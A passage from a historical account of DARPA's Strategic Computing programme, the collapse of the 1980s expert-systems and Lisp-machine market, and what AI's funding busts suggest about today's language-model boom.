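Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge of the vehicle, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were far too cautious and, as he later recalled, "added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and Kelly settled for a schedule that they considered too hard, although he thought it was too easy.

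Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) near Denver. It was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with racks of computers inside. In the first version, the software steered it in four steps:

1. A video camera filmed the road ahead.
2. A vision program looked for the edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle.
3. Another program compared these points with the previous set, to catch obvious mistakes, and plotted a path.
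4. A control program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and corrected the steering and speed.

Late in 1984, DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally scheduled. Martin Marietta therefore used mostly off-the-shelf parts. The main trials went as follows.

| Date | What the vehicle had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight road for 1 km, driving blind for no more than a quarter of the way | Covered 1,016 metres at about 3.5 km/h, with 870 metres under visual control |
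| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h and turn round, with no blind driving | Passed, though it often behaved erratically |
| Summer 1987 | An experiment by Hughes, a company working on route planning | Drove across country around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route the software had chosen |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and steered around plastic rubbish bins |

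The cross-country run was a real achievement and the first of its kind, but the official demonstrations made the vision software look more capable than it was. The same program could find the edge of the road one day and lose it the next because of shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt left by heavy vehicles or, in autumn, low sun glittering on pebbles in the surface. The engineers also found that no single method worked on every road. One program assumed that the ground was flat. Another could handle hills but not curves, and a third could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

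Martin Marietta had a demonstration due every few months, so it chose whatever methods would pass the next one. The university researchers were supposed to use the Autonomous Land Vehicle to test riskier ideas, but the company needed it for rehearsals. The vehicle made more than 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration.

On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful trial, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site to decide what should happen next. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He complained that its engineers spent much of their time "shopping" for existing techniques instead of using the programme's own research. Kanade was not neutral, because his university was developing its own vehicle, but Martin Marietta's use of the flat-ground program supports his complaint.

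DARPA followed the panel's advice. It abandoned the milestones, stopped developing the vehicle and offered it to researchers as a shared test bed, but few wanted it. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army, the intended customer, had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. In April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, DARPA cancelled the test bed too.

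The ALV met its early deadlines, but these were a poor measure of progress toward the larger goal, because a method that worked at 10 kilometres an hour on a familiar road might never work at 60 across open country. DARPA's planners seem to have recognised this. When they revised the programme's goals in 1987, they dropped the 1993 target for a vision system that could scout in changing surroundings.

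### The cockpit, the fleet and speech

The pilot's associate began well. DARPA funded two competing teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, and each team matched the agency's money. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. The system took 180 minutes to do the calculations for a 30-minute flight. The Good Science Project, in an account of how DARPA worked with its military customers, points out that the project was not behind schedule, because the planners expected faster computers within a few years.

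The sponsors then asked for a system that would be ready to install in aircraft. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA imposed the change on the air force, partly because a presidential commission had urged the agency to build more prototypes. The Good Science Project writes that the air force chose it. Either way, the engineers could no longer risk experimenting, so they fell back on safer technology. The final version, from 1992, was officially an "unqualified success". Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who worked on the project, thought it had failed and said the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

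Naval battle management did best of the three. DARPA installed a test system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, fed it the same data the staff received, and let naval officers try each new version and ask for changes. By 1987 its first expert system, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, could do in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. The navy used it routinely. A related system aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was also useful, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so they improved it without seeing the classified information it used.

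Speech recognition met its original target, which was unusual for this programme. The plan called for a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker in an office. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon reached a vocabulary of 1,000 words with about 95% accuracy, and by the end of the programme researchers had systems that met the full target.

Like the Bakers' Dragon program of the 1970s, these speech recognition systems relied on statistics about sounds and word order, so that after "turn" the software would choose "right" rather than "write". Faster computers helped greatly because researchers had a method that could use the extra speed. Vision researchers also had faster machines by the end of the decade, but they still lacked reliable methods for interpreting an image.

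### The budget cuts of 1986

By then Strategic Computing had been through one financial crisis, which had little to do with the quality of the research. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Half the savings for 1986 had to come from the Defense Department. Reagan exempted military pay and his missile defence programme, so the rest of the department had to take larger cuts. DARPA protected its weapons projects and made most of its cuts in research.

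| Fiscal year | Original plan | Available for Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

The 1985 shortfall was less serious than it looks, because it came largely from moving work on a new chip material to the missile defence programme, but the 1986 cuts were real. Saul Amarel, the AI researcher who had succeeded Kahn, spent much of his two years at DARPA defending his budget. His superiors also took money for projects they preferred, including new anti-tank weapons.

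These cuts certainly hurt Strategic Computing's work on parallel computing, whose budget fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million during 1986 and to $20.7 million the next year. But spending on AI fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and in 1987 it rose to $22.9 million. Some people who worked on the programme believe the cuts explain why it did not achieve more. A shortage of money may have delayed the computers that some applications needed, but it doesn't explain why vision software was so fragile or why nobody could build a general expert system.

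### Schwartz and the wave

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, replaced Amarel in late 1987. He did not believe that DARPA's modest funds could push a technology toward a chosen goal. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. Schwartz compared Strategic Computing to a swimmer struggling against the current, and thought DARPA should behave like a surfer, watching for fields that were already moving fast and funding them.

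He did not think AI was one of them. He accepted that machine intelligence was possible in principle, but thought computers were still too slow and, more importantly, that the basic ideas were inadequate. Methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones, and more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to trying to reach the moon, which is possible, by rowing.

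Schwartz visited the laboratories and asked them to justify their funding. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, two of the field's leading researchers, helped present three years of measured progress in speech, vehicle navigation and language. According to people who were there, Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas". One person there decided that "we were going to get an 'F'" whatever they did. Feigenbaum, though, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

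Schwartz's office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987, counting both Strategic Computing and DARPA's ordinary research programme. By 1989 this had fallen to less than $31 million. Spending on expert systems, which Schwartz considered the purest example of the mistaken approach, fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge lost DARPA's support, and Teknowledge's research division closed.

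Schwartz cut AI mostly because of a judgement about the research. General budget pressure cannot explain these cuts as it explains those of 1986, because Strategic Computing received more money in 1988 than in any other year, just as Schwartz was reducing AI's share. The total did fall again, to below $100 million by 1990, and Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had recruited Schwartz, pressed him to cut AI further.

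Schwartz continued to support some AI research. He increased funding for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, and he began programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain. Later evidence supports much of his view of expert systems. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's research and had good reason to defend the technology, wrote in 1993 that it had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

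Schwartz's method of backing only fields that are visibly advancing risks abandoning a good field during a slow period. DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition in 1976, and the field became one of Strategic Computing's clearest successes after the agency returned to it. Robert Simpson, who managed AI research under Schwartz, argued that the savings were also trivial by military standards, since he could fund the whole field for a decade for the price of one bomber. Simpson did not persuade Schwartz, but Fields restored much of the money for basic AI research in the 1991 budget.

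### From thinking machines to fast machines

Schwartz thought parallel computing was moving fast. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of Strategic Computing, had supported the Connection Machine, a computer built by the company Thinking Machines with up to 64,000 small processors. DARPA had wanted it partly for AI, but scientists found that an improved version was also very good at ordinary calculation. Squires set himself a new target, a computer that could do a trillion calculations a second.

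This reversed DARPA's earlier position. In 1983 Cooper had told a supercomputer conference that his programme would concentrate on AI, and that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories. By the end of the decade, scientists and several federal agencies were asking for a national programme in high-performance computing, and DARPA already had the machines. Supporters justified the programme by "grand challenges", scientific problems that needed enormous amounts of calculation. The High-Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991. The White House requested $638 million for this work across the government in the 1992 budget, $149 million more than the year before.

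DARPA never announced that it had given up on the original goal. Squires drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that moved machine intelligence from its own level in the pyramid into "software", but the agency never released it. DARPA published no annual report on the programme after 1988, and in March 1990 Fields, by then the director, testified to Congress about the agency's budget without mentioning Strategic Computing by name. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed" when the programme ended on 30 June 1993.

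In May 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for favouring Thinking Machines and Intel in the new programme and for neglecting software, without which the parallel computers were not very useful. Squires's response to the 1986 cuts may have contributed to the neglect of software. He had protected his prototype machines almost completely and cut the rest of his programme, including programming tools, by 86%. He lost his job in August 1993, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

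### What the applications bought

The most visible survivor was Navlab, a vehicle Carnegie Mellon had built from a Chevrolet van because its researchers couldn't get enough time on the ALV. The first Navlab moved at ten centimetres a second in early tests, but the researchers had no public demonstrations to prepare for, so they could risk failure. Budget cuts had reduced the university's planned fleet from five vehicles to one, but the work continued after DARPA cancelled the ALV. A later Navlab reached 62 miles an hour on the highway using neural networks, which the original plan had largely left out. In the early 1990s DARPA began another programme of unmanned ground vehicles, this time with the army's money and support.

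Speech recognition went into military and commercial products. DARPA estimated that by 1988 the programme had also helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. Popular accounts also credit the programme with DART, software for planning the movement of troops and supplies that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Some claim that DART repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years, but any such estimate depends on guessing what the planners would have done without it.

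The value of naming applications depends first on how much of the money they brought in. The Good Science Project credits them with winning DARPA a larger computing budget, and Cooper had good reason to think that Congress and the armed services would not pay for better chips and parallel computers for their own sake. But Congress was so worried about Japan that it might have approved a large programme with vaguer goals. The applications probably made the money easier to get, but crediting them with the whole billion dollars would be too generous.

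The bargain was still good for computing research as a whole. The ALV's first phase cost little more than 1% of the programme's total, and the money that left AI mostly stayed in computing. For AI itself, the gains and losses were much closer. Strategic Computing was adding a little over $20 million a year to AI research in 1986 and 1987, but by 1989 Schwartz had cut about $16 million a year from AI and robotics. Researchers kept the benefit of several well-funded years but lost most of the annual increase.

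That loss is also hard to blame on the applications. Schwartz complained of a lack of new ideas rather than missed delivery dates, and he would probably have cut expert systems under Kahn's version of the plan too. Congress was pressing DARPA to show results by the late 1980s, though, and naming three products made it easier to see what was missing. The applications did clearer harm to the research itself, because the ALV's demonstrations used up time and money and discouraged engineers from trying anything new. The navy's system also had a named purpose, but its users wanted it, tested it every day and could tell the developers what to fix.

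## The collapse of the expert-systems market, 1987 to 1993

Private money paid for much of the expert-systems boom, although DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was also an important source of business. In 1986 forecasters expected the AI market to be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the start-ups of the period, puts actual revenue at about $400 million but warns that all such figures are rough. By 1993 the leading maker of AI computers was bankrupt, and the best-known software companies had merged, shrunk or begun moving into other work.

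### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge is a list of if-then rules, and the program, called an inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. One of its rules, slightly simplified, was:

- If the infection is meningitis and may be bacterial, the laboratory saw no organisms in the stained culture, and the patient has serious burns, then there is suggestive evidence that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the causes.

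The Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, also known as R1, to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered. Two of its rules, also simplified, were:

- If a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type are free, then connect the drive to both.
- If the next circuit board is a terminal interface with no panel space yet, and there are enough free slots for it, then check whether there is panel space.

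XCON's inference engine compared the rules with the current facts, chose one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. The action changed the facts, for example by recording that the disk drive now had two controllers, so different rules might apply next. The program repeated this cycle until the design was complete.

Specialists could read a rule and point out errors, and a programmer could then correct that rule without rewriting the whole program. A company could also buy a "shell", an inference engine with no rules, and add its own rules.

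### Why XCON impressed people

Digital's customers could choose from hundreds of components, and some orders left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, reports that many attempts to automate the job had failed.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon spent five or six days learning the basics, read two manuals, and wrote a version that could handle only the simplest orders. He then spent four months showing its output to specialists and correcting the rules they objected to. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that the program had 772 rules by June 1980. Of these, 480 concerned configuration and the rest were more general.

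In a formal test, six specialists spent one to two hours checking each of 50 orders. They traced the mistakes to 12 faulty pieces of knowledge, and after corrections XCON got all 50 orders right. Because the retest used the same orders, it showed that the mistakes could be fixed but didn't measure how often XCON would fail on new ones. Digital's use of XCON for over 500 real orders in the following months was more persuasive evidence.

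The rules also limited the combinatorial explosion. On average, any of three rules could follow the previous one, and a typical order took about 800 steps, so a program that tried every sequence would never have finished. McDermott's rules were specific enough that XCON could almost always pick an acceptable next step. It sometimes had to try several sequences only when arranging circuit boards on a connection called the Unibus.

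A programmer who helped move XCON to Digital gives a less flattering account in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*. New rules often sent the program into endless loops, so its developers added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order. They also wrote complicated conventional code for the Unibus. The comment was written long afterwards, but it fits McDermott's description of the Unibus as the hard part.

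Digital said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, a claim that textbooks and magazines often repeated. The company was unusually well placed to benefit. Its sales were $12.74 billion in fiscal 1989, according to the news report *Down Time*, so even a small improvement in handling orders was worth a lot. Few other companies had a task as narrow, well documented and frequent.

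### The cost of keeping the rules up to date

Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned Congress about Japan, argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. He had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two of the main companies selling expert-system software, so he stood to gain from the spending he called for.

XCON had about 750 rules when it reached Digital, 2,500 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) found that about half of them changed every year. At the 1987 total, that is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Digital kept introducing new products, so the work could never be finished, and the rules became harder to change safely as their number grew. The company eventually designed a new programming language to make the rules easier to maintain.

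People who could do this work were scarce. Nobody in Digital's first maintenance group knew the language XCON used, and the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Digital later trained its own staff through a fourteen-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989, 59 technical staff were maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the boom.

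If each of them cost $100,000 a year, Digital was spending about $6 million to save $40 million. But a company that saved a twentieth as much would have gained only $2 million. It would still have had to interview specialists, write the rules and revise them whenever its business changed, when the boom had raised the wages of people who could do this work.

The software companies underestimated this problem. They had hoped to sell shells as finished products, but most customers couldn't fill them without help. Teknowledge demonstrated its $12,000 shell with a program that chose wine for a meal, which did not impress corporate buyers. The company ended up selling consulting, which could grow only as fast as it hired people. By 1988 it was also competing with a $99 shell for personal computers, and it lost $10 million that year on revenue of $14 million.

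Most shells also used Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers but rare in business. A useful expert system needed data from the company's other computers, and few corporate programmers could write the code to connect them. Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the systems built in the 1980s into regular use.

### Did the systems work?

Expert systems were brittle. They became unreliable as soon as a case fell outside their rules and, having no common sense, could give an absurd answer without warning. Some also solved a problem that mattered less than it seemed. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a paper for the main American AI conference, gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job.

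Companies may have given up expert systems more for organizational reasons than because the systems were brittle. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Most had fallen out of use by 1992, while about a third were thriving. Systems were abandoned mainly because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the handover to maintenance had gone badly, or the company's priorities had changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why some systems lasted and others did not.

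People may find it easier to blame a reorganisation than to admit that a system they championed was poor. The catalogue probably also missed many prototypes that never went into use. But Gill's findings fit Digital's experience. They also count against McDermott's 1984 argument that disappointed customers would stay because they still had something useful, since many companies apparently let useful systems lapse.

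Some customers did very well. American Express used an expert system to help decide whether to approve credit-card purchases, and productivity savings alone gave it an estimated annual return of 45% to 67%. *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter of the period, described corporate users as increasingly confident, although their computing departments remained mostly sceptical. The newsletter sold advice on expert systems, which gave it an incentive to be optimistic, but buyers could plausibly be satisfied even while the sellers went broke.

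### Symbolics

A group mainly from MIT's AI laboratory founded Symbolics in 1980 to sell Lisp machines, computers with processors designed for the Lisp programming language. Ordinary computers of the time ran large Lisp programs slowly and had too little memory for them. The Symbolics machine also had a mouse, windows and excellent programming tools, years before these were common. The company had 300 employees at the start of 1984 and later more than 1,000. By 1986 it held 58% of the $200 million Lisp machine market.

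Its sales then fell quickly, as these figures from Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper, show.

| Fiscal year | Products | Training, consulting and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

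Cheaper general-purpose workstations were the main cause of the collapse. In 1988 a machine in the main Symbolics range cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun Microsystems sold a workstation starting at $14,000 that ran Lisp well enough and could do many other jobs. Like the engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project, Symbolics was trying to keep a specialised processor ahead of ordinary ones that other companies sold in much larger numbers.

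Lisp machine makers were also running out of customers. By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide, and one industry analyst suggested there might be fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines.

Symbolics made things worse. Its engineers designed their own displays and much else that they could have bought, and major products arrived one or two years late. Many customers wanted only the software, but the company would not sell it without the machine. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it soon no longer needed. Tom Knight, one of the designers of the original Lisp machine, thought Symbolics badly needed better managers but would probably have struggled even with them.

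A new chief executive cut Symbolics' staff to 450 after 1988, and the company briefly made money again. In July 1991, *The Lisp Machine*, by Symbolics employee Withington (1991), still called rumours of the machine's death "greatly exaggerated". Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993. Its main rival, Lisp Machines Inc., had filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and Texas Instruments had dropped its own model in 1991.

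Symbolics might have failed even if every expert system had worked perfectly, because its customers could run similar software on cheaper computers.

### Why databases became an industry

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and let people ask for what they want without specifying how to find it. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold them. Both earned their inventors Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. But only database companies, such as Oracle, went on to become some of the most successful businesses in the world. Haigh argues that expert systems did not match this success because most companies could not build the skills needed to use them.

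The need for specialists is only part of the explanation, because databases need them too. The bigger difference was probably the information customers had to supply. A company buying a database already had written records of its orders, accounts and payroll, and its clerks added to them in their daily work. A company buying an expert-system shell had to extract knowledge that its specialists had never written down, and start again for each new task. A database also served every department, so the cost of a few specialists was spread across the company.

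The two technologies eventually merged in part, as Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more, which helps explain why the name lost favor more than the techniques did. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak of the boom, and neural network researchers were describing their work as machine learning or pattern recognition.

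### The comparison with large language models

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the present one in large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. He sees both technologies as ways of capturing human knowledge, and he thinks excitement ran ahead of careful analysis in both periods. At the conference where he presented his paper, the number of papers with large language models in their titles rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

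He also points out how much bigger the present boom is. Companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 and more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, which is over 80 times as much after adjusting for inflation. Small firms made Lisp machines mainly for research laboratories, while some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI chips.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of expectations, funding dries up and researchers avoid the technology's name, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes one tool among many. In "explosion", the technology transforms the world as the internet did. He hopes for realism but does not rule out the other two.

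A full repeat of the 1980s looks unlikely in late 2026. AI products have more than a billion users, who did not need to learn Lisp or write thousands of rules. A developer trains a model once, supplies it to everyone and can improve it for all customers at once. In this respect, language models resemble relational databases more than expert systems. They also handle far more subjects than XCON or MYCIN did, although they still present some errors with confidence, and nobody can correct these by finding the faulty rule.

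The difficulty of fitting AI into a company's existing work is a closer parallel. Senator cites an estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Many expert systems likewise never got past the prototype. But the estimate dates from 2025 and covers older models, and he also reports that 78% of organisations were already using AI for at least one task.

Investors can lose money on a technology even when it is widely used. Symbolics lost its market to cheaper machines while people were still writing Lisp, and it still had to pay for offices it had leased because it expected to grow. A company that builds data centres could fail in the same way if the customers it expected choose a cheaper rival, even if more people use AI every year.

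## What the cases have in common, and what overpromising cost

The table gives short answers to the four questions for each case.

| Case | Promise | Results when the money stopped | What else moved the funder | Loss, and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, US, 1966 | Useful translations within about five years | Rough output that needed human editors | Plenty of human translators; a purely practical yardstick | Most federal funding, about 20 years |
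| Lighthill report, UK, 1973 | All-purpose machine intelligence, perhaps in the 1980s | Robots and programs for toy worlds; a few lasting methods | A feud at Edinburgh; expensive computers; the choice of reviewer | Secure funding for basic AI, most of a decade |
| DARPA, 1970s | Speech understanding with 1,000 words in five years | One system that met the target on paper | Pressure for military relevance | The speech programme, about eight years; robotics money at SRI |
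| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1992 | Very fast logic machines, with hints of thinking computers | The lower speed target; machines that few outsiders used | The end of a ten-year plan | ICOT, for good; the ministry kept funding computing |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1986–1990 | A scout vehicle, a cockpit assistant and a fleet planner | Early vehicle tests passed; a fleet planner in routine use | A deficit law; a new manager's doubts; demand for fast computers | About a third of DARPA's AI spending, partly restored in 1991 |
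| Expert systems, 1987–1993 | A specialist's skill in a few hundred rules | Some very profitable systems and many abandoned ones | Cheap workstations; scarce programmers; company reorganisations | The Lisp machine industry, for good |

### What stopped the money

In two cases, the funder would probably have paid for longer if researchers had promised less. American agencies paid for machine translation mainly because they expected translations they could use, and after a decade they had none that saved them money. John Pierce, who chaired the ALPAC committee, was willing to support the study of language by computer as a science, so researchers might have kept some of the money if they had asked for it on those terms. The companies that sold expert-system shells also depended on the claim that customers could fill the shells with rules themselves, and most customers couldn't.

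Both claims were about a product that somebody was paying for. The famous predictions of human-level machines seem to have done less direct damage. Herbert Simon missed two deadlines badly, but neither coincided with a funding collapse. His ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, when ARPA was still generous, and his twenty-year deadline for machines that could do any human work passed in 1980, just before governments and investors invested heavily in expert systems.

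In Britain, broken promises gave the SRC a reason to do what it already wanted to do. It had doubts about Edinburgh before Lighthill began, and it could have refused the university an American computer without reviewing the whole of AI. A refusal based on cost and bad management would have hurt only one department, but Lighthill based his argument on the disappointments of the entire field, which damaged confidence in AI researchers across the country. George Heilmeier's demands on the American laboratories were a milder case. He cared more about other military projects, but he settled for redirecting their work.

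In other cases, researchers could not have changed the outcome by promising less. A deficit law forced the 1986 cuts in Strategic Computing, the Fifth Generation project reached the end of its plan, and Symbolics lost its customers to cheaper workstations. Jack Schwartz's later cuts at DARPA are harder to classify. He thought AI had run out of ideas, and he could have concluded that even if the field had promised nothing.

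The computer scientist James Hendler also attributes the 1980s collapse largely to causes other than broken promises. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a guide for language researchers who talk to journalists, summarises the three causes Hendler gives. American government cuts in the 1970s took effect five to ten years late, because projects already approved ran their course. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Hardware also became much cheaper, which upset the balance of power in research.

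The fall of Symbolics supports the point about hardware. The argument about delayed cuts is less convincing, because the main American universities kept most of their funding in the 1970s and DARPA greatly increased its spending after 1983. Still, Hendler is right that a cut can take years to have visible effects, so the date a laboratory closes is a poor guide to when its funder lost confidence.

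### When a promise becomes dangerous

Researchers in many fields promise too much and keep their grants. AI researchers were unusually exposed to cuts, partly because so few people controlled the money. Heilmeier and Schwartz could each alter the prospects of American AI by changing their minds, and British researchers had few other funders to turn to when the SRC lost confidence in the field. A single funder can also be loyal, as Japan's trade ministry was when it paid for an eleventh year, so relying on one makes a field's income less predictable but not always smaller.

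American speech researchers benefited from having a second funder. According to Haigh's column *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, IBM had started working on speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted a new market for its large computers. It was therefore still paying for the research after DARPA stopped in 1976.

Many projects also had no users outside the laboratory who wanted the results for their own work. The navy's fleet planner had such users, but the autonomous land vehicle did not, so nobody outside the programme had a reason to defend it. When a project has no users, a funder can do little except compare the results with what was promised.

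Dated targets were most harmful when they set an exact date for a vaguely defined ability. With a target like "machine intelligence by 1980", critics know which year to wait for, but researchers can't show that they are halfway there. A date can protect researchers if they and their funder have agreed on a suitable test, as DARPA and its speech researchers did when they resumed work in 1984.

Finally, the label "artificial intelligence" covered very different kinds of work, including theorem provers, robots, speech recognisers and programs that helped chemists. In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, Haigh draws on Agar to argue that this "creative blurring of categories" let researchers make vast promises based on narrow achievements. It also left them open to criticism from anyone who questioned the link between a particular technique and general intelligence. Researchers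 with modest aims worked under the same label, so they were also blamed for predictions they had never made.

### What AI lost

The institutions that lost money fared very differently. Edinburgh revived quickly under Alvey, while the Lisp machine makers never recovered. The effect on careers is harder to measure. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped AI courses after the boom, or that established professors left the field in large numbers. AI's place in teaching even became more secure. He reports in his Communications of the ACM column on the boom that a 1991 model curriculum from the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main American computing societies, made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. But grants for AI research became harder to get, so much of the harm to careers fell on graduate students and postdoctoral researchers,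 who had made none of the promises.

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Some of this decline probably did not hurt research, because the main American conference was beginning to feel like a trade show by 1984, and salespeople and recruiters had little reason to attend once the market collapsed.

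Haigh also points out that four of the first ten Turing Award winners worked on AI, but nobody won the award for AI between 1995 and 2010. An earlier gap was longer, though, and it covered both the steady growth of the 1970s and the whole boom of the 1980s. After Simon and Allen Newell won in 1975, the next award for AI went to Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy in 1994. Prizes also come long after the work they recognize. Judea Pearl ended the second gap in 2011 with work on probability that he had largely set out in a 1988 book. The awards are better evidence of what other computer scientists admired than of how much money AI had or how good the research was.

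Printed mentions of AI have a similar weakness. They were still falling in 2010, two years before a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and helped to start a new boom. Mentions evidently track the popularity of a name more closely than the state of the research. They also come from books in English, so they can miss trends elsewhere. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

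### Changing the name

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, and many people did. In the 1990s, companies used the name "business logic" to sell the same kind of rule-based program they had called an expert system. Researchers chose titles such as "informatics" or "analytics", according to *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022). Neural network specialists generally called their work machine learning, partly, Haigh thinks, because AI had acquired a stigma.

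Some historians say that this also happened in the 1970s. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, write that many researchers avoided the term for a decade after the 1974 cuts and preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". This is doubtful, because printed mentions of AI and membership of its main American society both rose during those years. Haigh also cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers had identified with pattern recognition or machine learning since the 1950s. These researchers had never used the name "artificial intelligence", so they were not avoiding it.

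The same caution applies to later examples. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, points out that the 1986 paper that popularised the standard method for training neural networks never mentions AI. Fear of a stigma is an unlikely explanation, because the AI boom was at its height in 1986 and the label could still attract money. The paper came from a different community, and its first author worked in a psychology department. This division was still visible in 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers and few were interested.

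A new name helps researchers who need a grant, but it can prolong the damage to the old name's reputation. If people call their successes business logic or machine learning, outsiders will associate AI mainly with its failures, and the next researcher will have even more reason to avoid the term. Hendler described much the same process when he complained that researchers disowned expert systems.

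### The trouble with summers and winters

Galanos uses the renaming to argue that historians should drop the metaphor of AI winters altogether. In his view, the metaphor suggests that technical work stopped, when researchers were continuing it under other names and sometimes founding new disciplines. His example is ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled pictures used to train AlexNet. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet discussed images on the internet and avoided the term AI.

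Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe a larger omission. In the 2000s many researchers worked on the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on the web so that programs could reason about it and act for their users. The Semantic Web used logic and stored knowledge, the traditional methods of AI, but the standard classification of computer science puts it under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs and found that the charts generally showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter and that none mentioned the Semantic Web.

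They then combined the charts by rescaling each one to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. This is a good way to show what people believe about the history, but it makes a shallow dip look as deep as a collapse. The charts are also not independent, since the one in *A Brief History of AI* is adapted from another in the same collection.

That article also shows how the familiar story can distort the events. Toosi and colleagues write that AI "essentially" fell apart twice. ALPAC assessed machine translation and Lighthill's main target was robot-building, but the article says both reports were mostly about neural networks. A writer who expects one winter with one cause can easily merge two reports, written seven years apart in different countries, into a single verdict on neural networks.

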